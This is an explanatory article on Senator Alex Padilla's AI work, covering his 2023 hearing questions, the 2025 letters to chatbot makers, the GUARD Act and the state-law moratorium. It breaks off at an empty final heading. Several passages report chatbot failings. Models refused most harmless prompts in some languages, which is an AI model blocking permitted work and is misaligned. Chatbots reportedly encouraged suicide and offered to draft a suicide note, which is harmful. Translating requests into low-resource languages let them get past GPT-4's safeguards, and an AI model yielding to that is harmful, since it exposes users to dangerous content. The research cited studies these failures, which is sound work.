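# Senator Alex Padilla on AI Chatbots, Youth Safety and State AI Laws

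## Padilla's career and his 2023 questions about AI and language

Alex Padilla is a Democratic United States senator from California. He trained as an engineer and was the state's chief election officer before he entered the Senate in 2021. His work on artificial intelligence (AI) includes questions about language and fairness at a 2023 hearing, letters to three chatbot companies in 2025, opposition to federal limits on state AI laws, and bills on AI in elections. Steve Padilla, the California state senator who wrote the state's chatbot law, SB 243, is a different person.

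Padilla grew up in Pacoima, a working-class part of Los Angeles, and earned a mechanical engineering degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1994. He worked as an engineer and as an aide to Senator Dianne Feinstein before holding elected office. Voteview's *PADILLA, Alejandro (Alex) (1973-)*, an entry in a database of congressional careers, lists his service on the Los Angeles City Council from 1999 to 2006, in the California State Senate from 2006 to 2014, and from 2015 to 2021 as California's secretary of state, the official who runs the state's elections.

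The last of those jobs explains the most about his AI work. According to the Office of Senator Alex Padilla's *About Alex*, he helped set up automatic and same-day voter registration and secured $500 million to upgrade the state's voting systems to higher security standards. His later bills on AI in elections deal with a process he had overseen himself. His engineering degree explains less, since his 2023 questions were about who the technology serves and hardly touched on how it works. He took his Senate seat in January 2021, filling the vacancy left when Kamala Harris became vice president, and won election to it in November 2022.

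### Committee seats and powers

Padilla sits on five committees in the Congress that ends in January 2027, and two of them matter for AI. The Judiciary Committee handles a wide range of legislation, oversees the Department of Justice and the courts, and is the first to review every nominee for a federal judgeship. Its Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the 2023 hearing. The Congressional Record (2025) lists Padilla eighth of the ten Democrats on the full committee, which makes him a fairly junior member.

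Padilla is the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, on the Committee on Rules and Administration. The encyclopedia entry *United States Senate Committee on Rules and Administration* lists federal elections, corrupt practices and presidential succession among the committee's subjects. His office's *Committee Assignments* adds oversight of Capitol operations. Bills about AI in election campaigns fall naturally to this committee, but most bills about chatbots don't.

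None of this lets a minority senator force a company to do anything. The Senate does that with a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or appear as a witness. Most Senate committees, including Judiciary, issue a subpoena only with the ranking member's agreement or after a committee vote, according to *Democrats Flip the Senate*, a November 2026 client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block. A ranking member can therefore withhold consent and make the chair hold a vote, which the majority will normally win. The ranking member cannot issue a subpoena alone, and other minority members cannot force a vote by withholding consent.

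Senators in the minority have to rely on persuasion and publicity. They can question witnesses at hearings the majority calls, send those witnesses questions for the record (written questions they answer in writing after the hearing), introduce bills and write letters. A company that ignores such a letter faces bad press but no legal penalty. Padilla was in this position when he wrote to the chatbot companies in 2025. In May 2023 the Democrats held the majority, but he chaired neither the Judiciary Committee nor its technology subcommittee, so he could not have compelled an answer then either.

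Democrats won control of the Senate in the elections of 3 November 2026, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*, and they will have 56 of the 100 seats. Padilla is the obvious candidate to chair the Rules Committee from January 2027, though he does not formally hold the post yet. *Committee Musical Chairs* (2026), a July outlook that assumed a Republican Senate, projected that he would remain the committee's top Democrat. It also explains that the majority party chairs every committee, so the chairs change parties when control of the chamber does. Seniority on the committee usually decides who becomes chair, but this is a custom, and a party can pass over a senator.

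The Senate Democratic Caucus' *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026), published on 3 December, lists Padilla as Chief Deputy Whip but does not cover committee chairs. Lawmakers work out most of these assignments informally in the weeks after an election and formalize them in January, according to K&L Gates' *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). The whip job should not prevent Padilla from chairing a committee. Party rules limit the Whip, who will be Brian Schatz of Hawaii, to one committee or subcommittee leadership post. Even if Democrats applied the same limit to Padilla, he could keep his lead role on the Rules Committee and give up the one on the immigration subcommittee.

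As chair he would set the committee's agenda, and his party would have the votes to approve a subpoena over Republican objections. That would help him most on elections. On Judiciary he would be one of several majority members, probably under Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island, who plans to succeed the retiring Dick Durbin as the committee's top Democrat.

### The hearing of 16 May 2023

The technology subcommittee met less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and for several senators the hearing was their first extended look at the technology. The chair, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, opened by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. The witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer of IBM; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of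 current AI. Much of the session was about whether Congress should license powerful AI systems. Altman and Marcus favored licensing, while Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses of AI.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Padilla began by pointing out that AI was not new, and that anyone with a smartphone already used it in suggested replies and autocorrect. He then turned to large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and generate chatbots' replies. He said that, as he understood it, most research on measuring and reducing unfairness in these models had concentrated on English, while other languages had "received comparatively little attention or investment".

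Padilla argued that social media companies had not put enough money into content moderation in languages other than English, and he worried about "repeating social media's failure in AI tools and applications". His concern covered users in the United States as well as abroad, since many people in the country prefer to communicate in another language. He then asked Altman and Montgomery how their companies were ensuring that their models included different languages and cultures, and whether this was even a focus of product development.

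The comparison with social networks is a good one. Users could post and read in any language they could type, but the systems for catching harmful posts lagged in languages such as Burmese and Spanish. The worry about AI is that a chatbot could likewise be fluent in a language while the measures meant to keep it safe and fair work poorly in that language.

Montgomery answered first. She said IBM had always focused on bias, sought diversity among the people who train its tools, and been one of the first companies to release open-source toolkits for detecting and reducing bias. Padilla interrupted to ask specifically about language, which she had not addressed. She replied that IBM had no consumer platform, but that the models it helped its clients deploy were "available in many languages".

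Altman gave the example of Icelandic, a language with few speakers, which OpenAI had worked with Iceland's government to include in its model. He hoped for similar partnerships for other small languages. He said that OpenAI's earlier models had been good at English and weak in other languages, but that GPT-4, its newest at the time, was "pretty good at a large number of languages", including many far down a ranking by number of speakers. On culture, he said that OpenAI wanted to work with people who had particular data sets and to collect a representative set of values from around the world.

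These answers addressed about half of the question. Altman gave reason to think OpenAI cared whether its model could speak Icelandic, but not that the model was as safe or as fair in Icelandic as in English, which was the concern Padilla had started with. A few minutes earlier, Altman had told Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that GPT-4 refused certain requests, such as those for violent content or content encouraging self-harm. He did not say whether it refused them as reliably in other languages, and Padilla did not ask. Padilla could have asked for refusal rates in Spanish, Tagalog and Punjabi alongside the English rate, which would have been harder to answer with an anecdote.

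Padilla said he was glad there was agreement on diversity and inclusion, and moved on. He said that only the largest companies could afford the data and computing power for these systems, and that the industry's workforce did not reflect the country's racial and gender makeup, which risked building existing inequities into the tools. He added that there was a lot of follow-up work to do. The hearing transcript lists written questions from Durbin, Blumenthal and two Republicans, John Kennedy and Thom Tillis, but none from Padilla.

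Finally, Padilla asked Montgomery which other kinds of AI the public and lawmakers should keep in mind besides the generative tools then in the news. She named none, but said that misleading generated content needed study, that AI had been around for a long time, and that Congress should regulate it where it affects people and society.

The Office of Senator Alex Padilla's *Padilla Raises Inclusivity Concerns at Committee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from the same day, presents the witnesses more favorably than the transcript does. It says Altman "committed to working with government" on inclusive access to AI, but Altman described only one project with Iceland and a hope for more. The release also notes that Padilla questioned witnesses that day at a second hearing, "Artificial Intelligence in Government", before the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee,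 but it gives the subject only as AI and quotes nothing from the exchange. Padilla had gone back and forth between the two rooms all morning, and joked that it was AI day on the Hill.

### Whether safety measures carry over to other languages

Padilla made a claim about research and a prediction about products, and both can now be checked. The claim about research has held up reasonably well. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a study of how often models refuse harmful requests in Somali compared with English, cites a 2025 survey that found safety research on language models was still strongly centered on English. Padilla was talking about fairness research, a neighboring field, so the match is close but not exact.

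The prediction also has a plausible mechanism, part of which Marcus had described to Hirono just before Padilla's turn. He said that current systems have no broad understanding of harm, and that developers collect and label examples so that the system in effect checks whether a new case resembles them. A model gains its general command of a language from vast quantities of ordinary text, but it learns to refuse in a later stage, from a much smaller set of examples. If most of those are in English, the model may interpret a dangerous request in Hausa correctly and still not treat it as dangerous.

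Researchers found this problem in GPT-4, the model Altman had praised. *SomaliBench Eval* describes work by Yong and colleagues, who showed that translating a request into a low-resource language (one with little digital text available for training) could get it past the model's safeguards.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) looked for the cause inside the models. The researchers wrote harmful prompts in four African languages (Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili), with one version translated literally from English and another adapted to the local culture. They then searched the models' hidden states, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text, for the pattern that accompanies a refusal in English. For most combinations of language and model, less than 10% of that signal remained.

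The same researchers also compared the two versions of each prompt using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. The scores ran from 0.95 to 0.996. The models therefore seem to have represented both versions as meaning the same thing, but failed later to connect that meaning to a refusal. This is close to the gap Padilla's comparison implied. However, a weak internal signal does not necessarily mean a harmful answer, and the 10% figure is not a refusal rate.

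*IndicSafe* (2026) is more useful for judging what models write. It tested models in South Asian languages with harmful and harmless prompts, and sorted the responses into categories including safe, unsafe, ambiguous and refusal. Several well-known models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, gave safe answers less often in Odia, Gujarati and Kannada than in Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, for which more training text exists. Some of that drop may reflect confusion rather than unsafe answers, because ambiguous answers and refusals were also unusually common in Odia and Kannada.

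*IndicSafe* also found a failure that Padilla had not mentioned, which was that models refused harmless prompts. In the worst case, a model from the French company Mistral refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. Such a chatbot is safe in a narrow sense but close to useless, which is unfair to people who mainly speak Punjabi. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the exact figures may be out of date.

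*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found a milder problem, with safeguards in other languages tending to be only slightly weaker than in English. Human annotators made the final decision on whether each response was acceptable. The gap varied by type of harm. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to bypass a model's safeguards, and strongest against intellectual property violations. In most languages, refusals usually included reasons or an ethical alternative.

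These findings can all be true, because the alarming numbers come mostly from languages with little training text, and from measuring the model's internal workings rather than its answers. Spanish, by far the most common language after English in California and nationwide, has abundant training text, so its speakers probably encounter something closer to a slight lag. Californians who speak Punjabi or Amharic have more reason to share Padilla's concern.

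## Chatbots and young users: the 2025 letters and what followed

### Written questions after the February 2025 hearing

After the Judiciary Committee's 19 February 2025 hearing on children's safety online, Padilla asked two witnesses, Carrie Goldberg and Stephen Balkam, in writing how the committee should respond to character-based chatbot apps. Many of these apps offer AI companions, chatbots built to act as a friend, partner or character in a lasting emotional relationship with the user. Padilla wrote that age-inappropriate chatbots had flooded many of the services, and that at least two people had died by suicide since 2023 after long conversations with chatbots.

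Goldberg, a lawyer who represents victims of online abuse, argued in Padilla and Goldberg's *Questions for the Record from Senator Alex Padilla* (2025) that companions are commercial products, so their makers have a duty not to release dangerous ones and app stores a duty not to sell them carelessly. She said that Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect these companies, because a chatbot's words come from the product itself. She also distinguished what a chatbot says from how it works. In her view, remembering past conversations and nudging users to keep talking are design decisions, which Congress can regulate with less worry about free speech.

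Balkam, who heads the Family Online Safety Institute, began with an easier step in his exchange with Padilla under the same title. He called warnings that a chatbot is not a person "the bare minimum". He also suggested that phrases about suicide, self-harm or severe loneliness should trigger a safety response. He suggested letting anyone use a very safe version of a chatbot and requiring an age check for users who wanted to discuss riskier topics. However, a teenager in crisis might face the age check just when they ask for help.

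Both witnesses favored treating chatbots as products. But Goldberg was wary of parental controls, because monitoring feels more intrusive when the product encourages children to confide secrets. Character.AI, one of the companies Padilla soon wrote to, was about to give parents more information about how their teenagers used its service.

### The letters of 2 April 2025

Padilla and Peter Welch, a Democratic senator from Vermont, wrote to Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), Chai Research (Chai) and Luka (Replika). Users of these services can create their own chatbots or talk to ones made by other users, according to CNN's *Senators demand information from AI companion apps following kids' safety concerns, lawsuits* (2025). Some Character.AI bots helped users practice a foreign language, while others presented themselves as mental health professionals.

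The senators cited the case of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. He had been talking to a Character.AI bot modeled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, said in KQED's *AI Companions Can Be a Seductive Risk for Teens* that she had thought he was using his phone for games, sports and talking to friends. She sued Character.AI in October 2024, alleging that its chatbots had drawn him away from his family, held sexually explicit conversations with him and failed to respond properly when he mentioned self-harm. Two more families sued that December.

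The senators' letter to Chai (Office of Senator Padilla, 2025) explains how they thought a companion chatbot could endanger a user. The chatbot is always available and gives the user constant attention through expressive messages, agreement, AI-generated selfies and convincing voice calls. The user becomes attached to it, trusts it more than they should because the relationship feels close, and tells it about their moods, relationships and thoughts of self-harm. The senators called chatbots "wholly unqualified to discuss" these subjects. They thought the risk was greatest for children, teenagers and people with mental illness, who might not realize they were talking to an AI or understand its limits.

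There is decent evidence that companies design companion chatbots to produce attachment. A researcher told Scientific American that two minutes after she downloaded a companion app, it sent her a message saying it missed her and offering a selfie. Some apps also delay their replies at random, because unpredictable rewards keep people coming back. But loneliness can precede chatbot use as well as follow it. KQED quoted a Character.AI user who had gone about ten years without friends and said the app helped a little. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who worked on studies of chatbot use, warned in Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* against calling chatbots good or bad in general, because their effects depend on their design and how people use them.

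The argument depends most on its last step, because telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts is harmful only if the chatbot responds badly. A good response could direct the person to help. Chai had already added a crisis feature when Motherboard tested its app, and the company supplied an example in which a chatbot gave a suicide hotline. The app still produced very harmful content about suicide when the reporters explicitly asked for it. The senators had good reason to ask both whether safety features existed and whether they worked.

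### Checking the two factual claims

The senators wrote that the average user spends about 60 to 90 minutes a day with these chatbots, which is about right for Character.AI. The Washington Post's *AI friendships claim to cure loneliness. Some are ending in suicide* (2024) reported an average of 93 minutes in September 2024, which China Daily (2024) attributed to the market intelligence firm Sensor Tower. Karandeep Anand, the company's chief executive, gave a figure of 80 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. These averages cover users of all ages, so they don't show how long teenagers spend. They also don't cover Chai or Replika, although the senators used the same range in their letter to Chai.

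The claim that at least two people had died by suicide since 2023 after extensive conversations with chatbots also holds up. Setzer was one, and the other, whom the senators did not identify, was probably a Belgian man in his thirties. Belga's *'We will live as one in heaven'* reported his 2023 death. He had spent six weeks discussing his fears about climate change with a chatbot called Eliza. His wife said Eliza had become his confidante, and it did not try to dissuade him when he shared suicidal thoughts. His case fits the senators' argument closely, but he was an adult, and the letters were mainly about minors.

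The senators used these deaths to argue that the harms were "not speculative". But a death can follow long conversations without being caused by them. The man's wife and his psychiatrist both believed he would have lived without the conversations. Their belief is stronger evidence than the timing alone, but it is still a judgment about one person. Other families have since come forward. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported on Juliana, a Colorado girl who started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

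### What the senators asked for

The most useful of the four requests was for all current and past safety measures, with dates and any studies of whether they worked. The dates would show whether a company had acted before the lawsuits. The studies would show whether it had measured, for example, how often a crisis message appeared when a user mentioned suicide, and a company without any would have had to admit that it didn't know whether its measures worked.

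The senators also asked what data the companies trained their models on, and how it affected how likely users were to encounter age-inappropriate or sensitive material. An answer could show whether a company had deliberately included sexual content or picked it up by accident in text from the internet. But training data would explain only part of a chatbot's behavior, because the people who create characters also write instructions for them. The senators called it critical to understand how the models learn to respond to conversations about mental health, but their question about data didn't ask that directly.

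The senators also asked for the name of whoever made safety decisions, the number of safety staff and when the company hired them, with separate figures for strategic hires, line staff and contractors. The answers would show whether a senior person was responsible for safety work or contractors did most of it. Finally, the senators asked how the companies looked after people who label disturbing data, enforce policies or test models by trying to make them misbehave. This affects child safety indirectly, since exhausted staff miss things and leave. The answers would also show whether a company had anyone doing this work.

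The senators did not ask how many users were minors, how often users mentioned self-harm or which features the companies used to keep people talking. The last omission is surprising, because the senators' own argument starts with those features, and Goldberg had said that Congress needed clarity about them. The senators also requested "prompt responses" but set no deadline.

### The companies' responses and later changes

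Chelsea Harrison, Character.AI's head of communications, told CNN that the company took safety "very seriously" and was in contact with both senators' offices. Her comments did not amount to written answers to the senators' four questions. Chai and Luka did not immediately respond to CNN's requests for comment.

Character.AI had already added a pop-up directing users who mentioned suicide or self-harm to a crisis line. A week before the letters, it had also announced a weekly email telling parents how long their teenager spent on the site and which characters they talked to most. Harrison also told KQED that teenagers got a separate version designed to show them less sensitive or suggestive content. The senators acknowledged new features at Character.AI and Chai but said their reliability was unclear (Office of Senator Welch, *Welch, Padilla Probe AI Chatbot Apps on Safeguards for Children*,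 2025). Harrison Dupré was more critical in *Senators Demand Safety Records from AI Chatbot Apps as Controversy Grows*, writing that Character.AI tended to promise new features after controversies and had repeatedly declined to explain how it assessed the platform's safety for minors.

Character.AI later added warnings about excessive use. It went much further in late October 2025, announcing that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. Lawsuits and the threat of legislation probably influenced that decision more than a letter sent nearly seven months earlier. The company has since settled several lawsuits, as Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) noted. Settlements spare families a trial, but no court then decides whether the chatbots caused the harm.

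### The letter to the Federal Trade Commission

On 21 October 2025 Padilla and Adam Schiff, California's other senator, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices. The FTC had announced a review of the risks of chatbots, and the senators wanted it to pay more attention to children.

The senators' main example was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Rancho Santa Margarita, California, who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They wrote in their letter that he and the chatbot had discussed his struggles and his plans "over 3,000 times" (Office of Senator Schiff, 2025). They may have confused his total number of chats with the number of times the subject came up, since they also wrote that his parents had found thousands of chats. According to the letter, ChatGPT discussed methods with him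 and offered to draft a suicide note. CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* reported that his parents were still campaigning for safeguards in August 2026.

Setzer had used an app built for role-play, but Raine had used a general assistant that many students use for homework. A law limited to companion apps might therefore miss cases like Raine's.

The senators asked the FTC to examine whether companies had tested their procedures for detecting a crisis, whether parents had adequate tools, and whether companies marketed chatbots to young people as companions. They wanted companies to disclose the limits of their safeguards and report failures to independent bodies. They raised sexual exploitation and called for clear penalties. They also asked about design choices that keep young people in harmful conversations, a subject the April letters had left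 out.

They also suggested that the FTC collect aggregated data on heavy users, especially teenagers, who abruptly stopped using a service after the company's own systems had flagged them for self-harm. The idea is clever because known cases mostly come from families who found the chats and went public, and the data might show how many others there could be. But people also stop using an app because they feel better, lose their phone or switch to a competitor, so the FTC would need to compare flagged users with equally heavy unflagged users. Even then, a company with poor detection would flag fewer people and could look safer than a careful one.

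In this letter, Padilla and Schiff asked the FTC for a briefing by 31 October. It is unclear whether the FTC replied or gave the briefing.

### The GUARD Act

A week after the letter to the FTC, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act, or GUARD Act. Welch became a cosponsor in December (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors*, 2025). Padilla is not a sponsor of the version that the Judiciary Committee approved 22-0 on 30 April 2026, but he voted for it.

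The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) would make companies keep everyone under 18 off AI companions. The amended text defines a companion as a chatbot that simulates a lasting relationship or emotional interaction in one of two ways. It may express continuing affection or engage with the user's emotional disclosures, or it may have a persistent persona and present itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. Character.AI's bots clearly fit. The Fulcrum's *Senate Committee advances bill banning AI companions for children* (2026) reported that the bill treats chatbots like ChatGPT differently, but the definition depends on what a chatbot does, so a general assistant that responds warmly to a distressed teenager might fall under it.

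Companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until users proved they were adults, check new users' ages and repeat the checks periodically. Typing in a birth date would not be enough. A company could rely on an identity document, on age information held by a bank, an app store or the maker of the device's operating system, or on another commercially reasonable method. The first version of the bill applied these checks to all chatbots, but Roll Call reported that the committee's amendment limited them to companion chatbots. Some news stories from that week therefore describe requirements no longer in the bill.

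Every chatbot would still have to disclose at the start of a conversation that it is not human, and none could claim to be a licensed professional such as a therapist. A company that broke these rules, the age-check requirements or the ban could face civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. The bill would also create criminal fines of up to $250,000 per offense for offering a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct, or that solicits, induces or coerces them into suicide, self-injury or violence. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company knew of the danger or recklessly disregarded it. These offenses would cover general assistants as well as companions, so the bill could apply to a case like Raine's even if ChatGPT fell outside the ban.

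### The dispute over age verification

Padilla told the committee he was concerned about "potential privacy and security risks with the age verification component" and hoped to help fine-tune it. He called the bill "very, very important". He did not propose specific wording in the remarks that Roll Call and The Fulcrum quoted.

His concern is reasonable, because a company can't identify minors without checking adults too. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Fulcrum that age verification becomes identity verification, which could discourage people from asking anonymously about politics or a medical problem. NetChoice, a technology industry group, told Roll Call that companies would collect sensitive documents that criminals could steal. That risk is real, though NetChoice's members also have a commercial interest in defeating the bill.

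The sponsors respond that companies have had their chance to protect children voluntarily. Blumenthal said he was "done with 'trust us'" and called the issue a matter of life or death, according to his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*. Duball's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* reports that Hawley called the bill's approach "very modest" and stressed that it did not ban all chatbots for children. The sponsors also have a practical point, since a ban that relies on children giving their real age would be easy to evade.

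The bill limits what companies can do with age data. They could collect only the minimum necessary, would have to encrypt it in transit and protect it from unauthorized access, and could not sell or share it. A company that hired an outside firm to do the checks would remain liable. These protections are useful but leave two gaps. Companies could keep the data for as long as was reasonably necessary to "maintain compliance", and the threat of a $250,000 penalty gives them a reason to keep proof of every check. The limits also don't cover users' conversations with chatbots. Padilla and Welch had warned that people confide their mental health problems to companions, and an age check could link those conversations to a real name.

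Congress could reduce both risks without dropping the age checks. It could require companies to delete documents as soon as they have confirmed a user's age, or to accept a yes-or-no age confirmation from an app store or device instead of collecting documents themselves. The bill permits the second option but does not require it.

Other critics object to the ban itself. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that companies facing large fines would block minors from useful tools rather than make fine distinctions (post quoted in The Record, *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*). Limiting the age checks to companions weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, because the definition of a companion is vague. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) called for parental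 controls, transparency and targeted safeguards instead of age verification and blanket bans. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, voted for the GUARD Act but wants to revise its ban. His own bill would have companies set up family accounts for users they know are under 13. The accounts would be optional for teenagers, and there would be no age verification. Companies would collect less data than under the GUARD Act, but a child could avoid the family account by lying about their age.

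The Judiciary Committee formally sent the GUARD Act to the full Senate on 11 May 2026. House members had introduced a companion bill on the day of the committee vote. Hawley pressed Majority Leader John Thune for an immediate floor vote, according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*. The House passed its own package of online safety bills in late June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators called that package "toothless" and that a Senate committee later advanced four competing proposals.

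In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that ran past Election Day, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The full Senate does not appear to have voted on the GUARD Act. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

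## State AI laws: opposing the moratorium and the executive order

With the GUARD Act still waiting for a vote, the rules on chatbots come mainly from the states. California had 20 AI laws in mid-2025 and 30 proposals before its legislature, according to CalMatters. That year Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing such laws, and when that failed, President Trump tried to limit the laws by executive order. Padilla opposed both attempts at preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject.

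### What the House passed

The moratorium proposed in Congress was part of Republicans' budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that the House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025. Republicans had changed the moratorium's wording since a committee approved it nine days earlier, so some news stories from that month quote a version without the final exceptions.

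Section 43201 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1* would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The last term covered any computational process that issues a score, classification or recommendation to materially influence or replace a human decision, which includes software well beyond chatbots, such as programs that rank job applicants or screen tenants. States could still have passed AI laws, but the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* considered them unlikely to pass laws they couldn't enforce.

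There were two exceptions. States could still enforce any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty. They could also enforce laws that helped AI along, but only if a law met several conditions at once:

- Its primary purpose and effect had to be removing legal obstacles to AI, or streamlining procedures such as permits and zoning to speed up its adoption.
- It could not impose substantive requirements on AI, for example on design, documentation or civil liability, unless they came from federal law or from a general law that treated comparable non-AI products the same way.
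- Any fee had to be reasonable, based on cost and equal to what comparable products paid.

A state's product liability law treats a chatbot like any other product, but its purpose isn't to speed up AI adoption, so it would have failed the first condition. A state would have had to argue that the law doesn't regulate AI at all. Lawsuits like Megan Garcia's against Character.AI depend on such general laws, and companies would probably have challenged that argument in court.

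### How the House text would have affected SB 243

State senator Steve Padilla's chatbot bill, SB 243, was moving through the California legislature at the same time. The version Axios described in early June 2025 would have barred operators from using a chatbot to boost user engagement and required a clear label saying that the bot is not human. Operators would also have had to report each year how many times they had detected suicidal thoughts, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention would have published the figures. Alex Padilla and Welch had not asked for that number in their letters to the chatbot companies two months earlier.

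California could still have passed SB 243, but the House text would have barred the state from enforcing any of these requirements until 2035. Companion chatbots are AI systems, and those available nationwide have entered interstate commerce. SB 243 was meant to protect users, so it could not qualify as a law that removes obstacles to AI. It also imposed design requirements (the engagement rule and the label) and a documentation requirement (the annual report) specifically on chatbots. None of the three requirements that Axios described depended on a criminal penalty.

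The state might have saved the bill from the moratorium by making violations a crime. This is a strange incentive to give a legislature, because the moratorium would have allowed the harshest version of a rule while blocking a milder one.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a revised SB 243 in October 2025. Operators must tell users that a companion chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might believe it was human, and must have a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. The House text was presumably meant to block these private suits too. It barred enforcement by a state, which does not obviously cover them, but it listed civil liability among the requirements that disqualified a law from the main exception.

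### The Senate version and the Byrd Rule

The moratorium was in a budget bill that Republicans were moving through budget reconciliation, a Senate procedure that lets a budget bill pass by simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. Republicans held 53 seats, so they could pass it without any Democratic votes, while an ordinary bill would have needed at least seven.

In return for that advantage, the Senate restricts what a reconciliation bill can contain. Under the Byrd Rule, any senator can object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy. Keeping such a provision takes 60 votes. The parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, gives an opinion on whether a provision breaks the rule. The House moratorium was vulnerable because, although the bill also included $500 million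 for new technology at the Commerce Department, the moratorium did not depend on that money. Inside Global Tech said it would likely have broken the rule.

Ted Cruz therefore rewrote it as a condition on spending. A state that wanted certain federal broadband money would have to pause enforcement of its AI laws for ten years. In theory, a state could keep its laws by giving up the money, but accounts differ on how much it would lose. The broadband program had $42.45 billion, and the bill would have added $500 million. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* describes the condition as applying to the additional funding, but Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat, argued that later wording still put the full $42 billion at risk. A state might give up its share of the $500 million, but few could afford to lose their share of the whole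 program.

Democrats hoped the parliamentarian would throw the provision out. Brian Schatz told Privacy Daily that it was "going to get bounced" because nobody believed it was mainly about the budget (*Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal*, 2025). Cruz replied that he had written it to survive. Hendrix (2025) reported in *Proposed Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws Clears Hurdle in US Senate* that on 21 June the parliamentarian allowed it to stay in the bill.

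### Padilla's objection and the 99-1 vote

Padilla had objected to the procedure from the start. In early June he told Axios that the moratorium "does not belong in a budget bill" and that it was "ludicrous" for Republicans to add it that way instead of working with Democrats on AI policy. (Steve Padilla, not Alex, says in the same article that "every option is on the table" when asked whether states should sue.) On 10 June Alex Padilla told Privacy Daily that the budget was the wrong place for an important conversation, and added, "I wouldn't want to go backward in California in this space."

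The parliamentarian's ruling weakened Padilla's first objection as a matter of Senate rules, but it didn't address his complaint that Republicans had cut Democrats out of a major decision on AI. His second objection, about substance, was brief. He did not name a California law he wanted to protect or claim that states should always write their own AI rules. Someone who shared his objections could still support a national standard that went through the normal process.

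The Senate removed the moratorium early on 1 July 2025. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) records a 99 to 1 vote for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against removing the moratorium, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. All 100 senators voted, so Padilla and Welch voted to remove it.

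Republicans had several reasons to join them. Rand Paul of Kentucky disliked the federal government telling states what to do on any subject. Others thought their own states had good AI laws, or worried about losing the broadband grants, as Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported. Seventeen Republican governors also opposed the moratorium. Blackburn said in MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* that Congress could not block state protections until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and online privacy. She wanted those federal laws to preempt state laws, so she did not oppose preemption in general.

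Blackburn had briefly accepted a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some kinds of state law. Critics said that even with those exemptions, states could still have lost the power to enforce any AI rule found to place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A company could have claimed such a burden from almost any child-safety rule that cost money to follow. Blackburn abandoned the deal, and Cruz then voted with her to remove the whole provision.

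The vote makes opposition to preemption look more widespread than it was. Cruz had championed the moratorium for weeks, yet he was one of the 99 senators who voted to remove it. By then the compromise had failed, and Republican leaders could lose only three of their own senators on the final bill, so supporters had little reason to keep fighting for the moratorium. The Senate passed the budget bill the same day by 51 votes to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie.

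### The case for preemption

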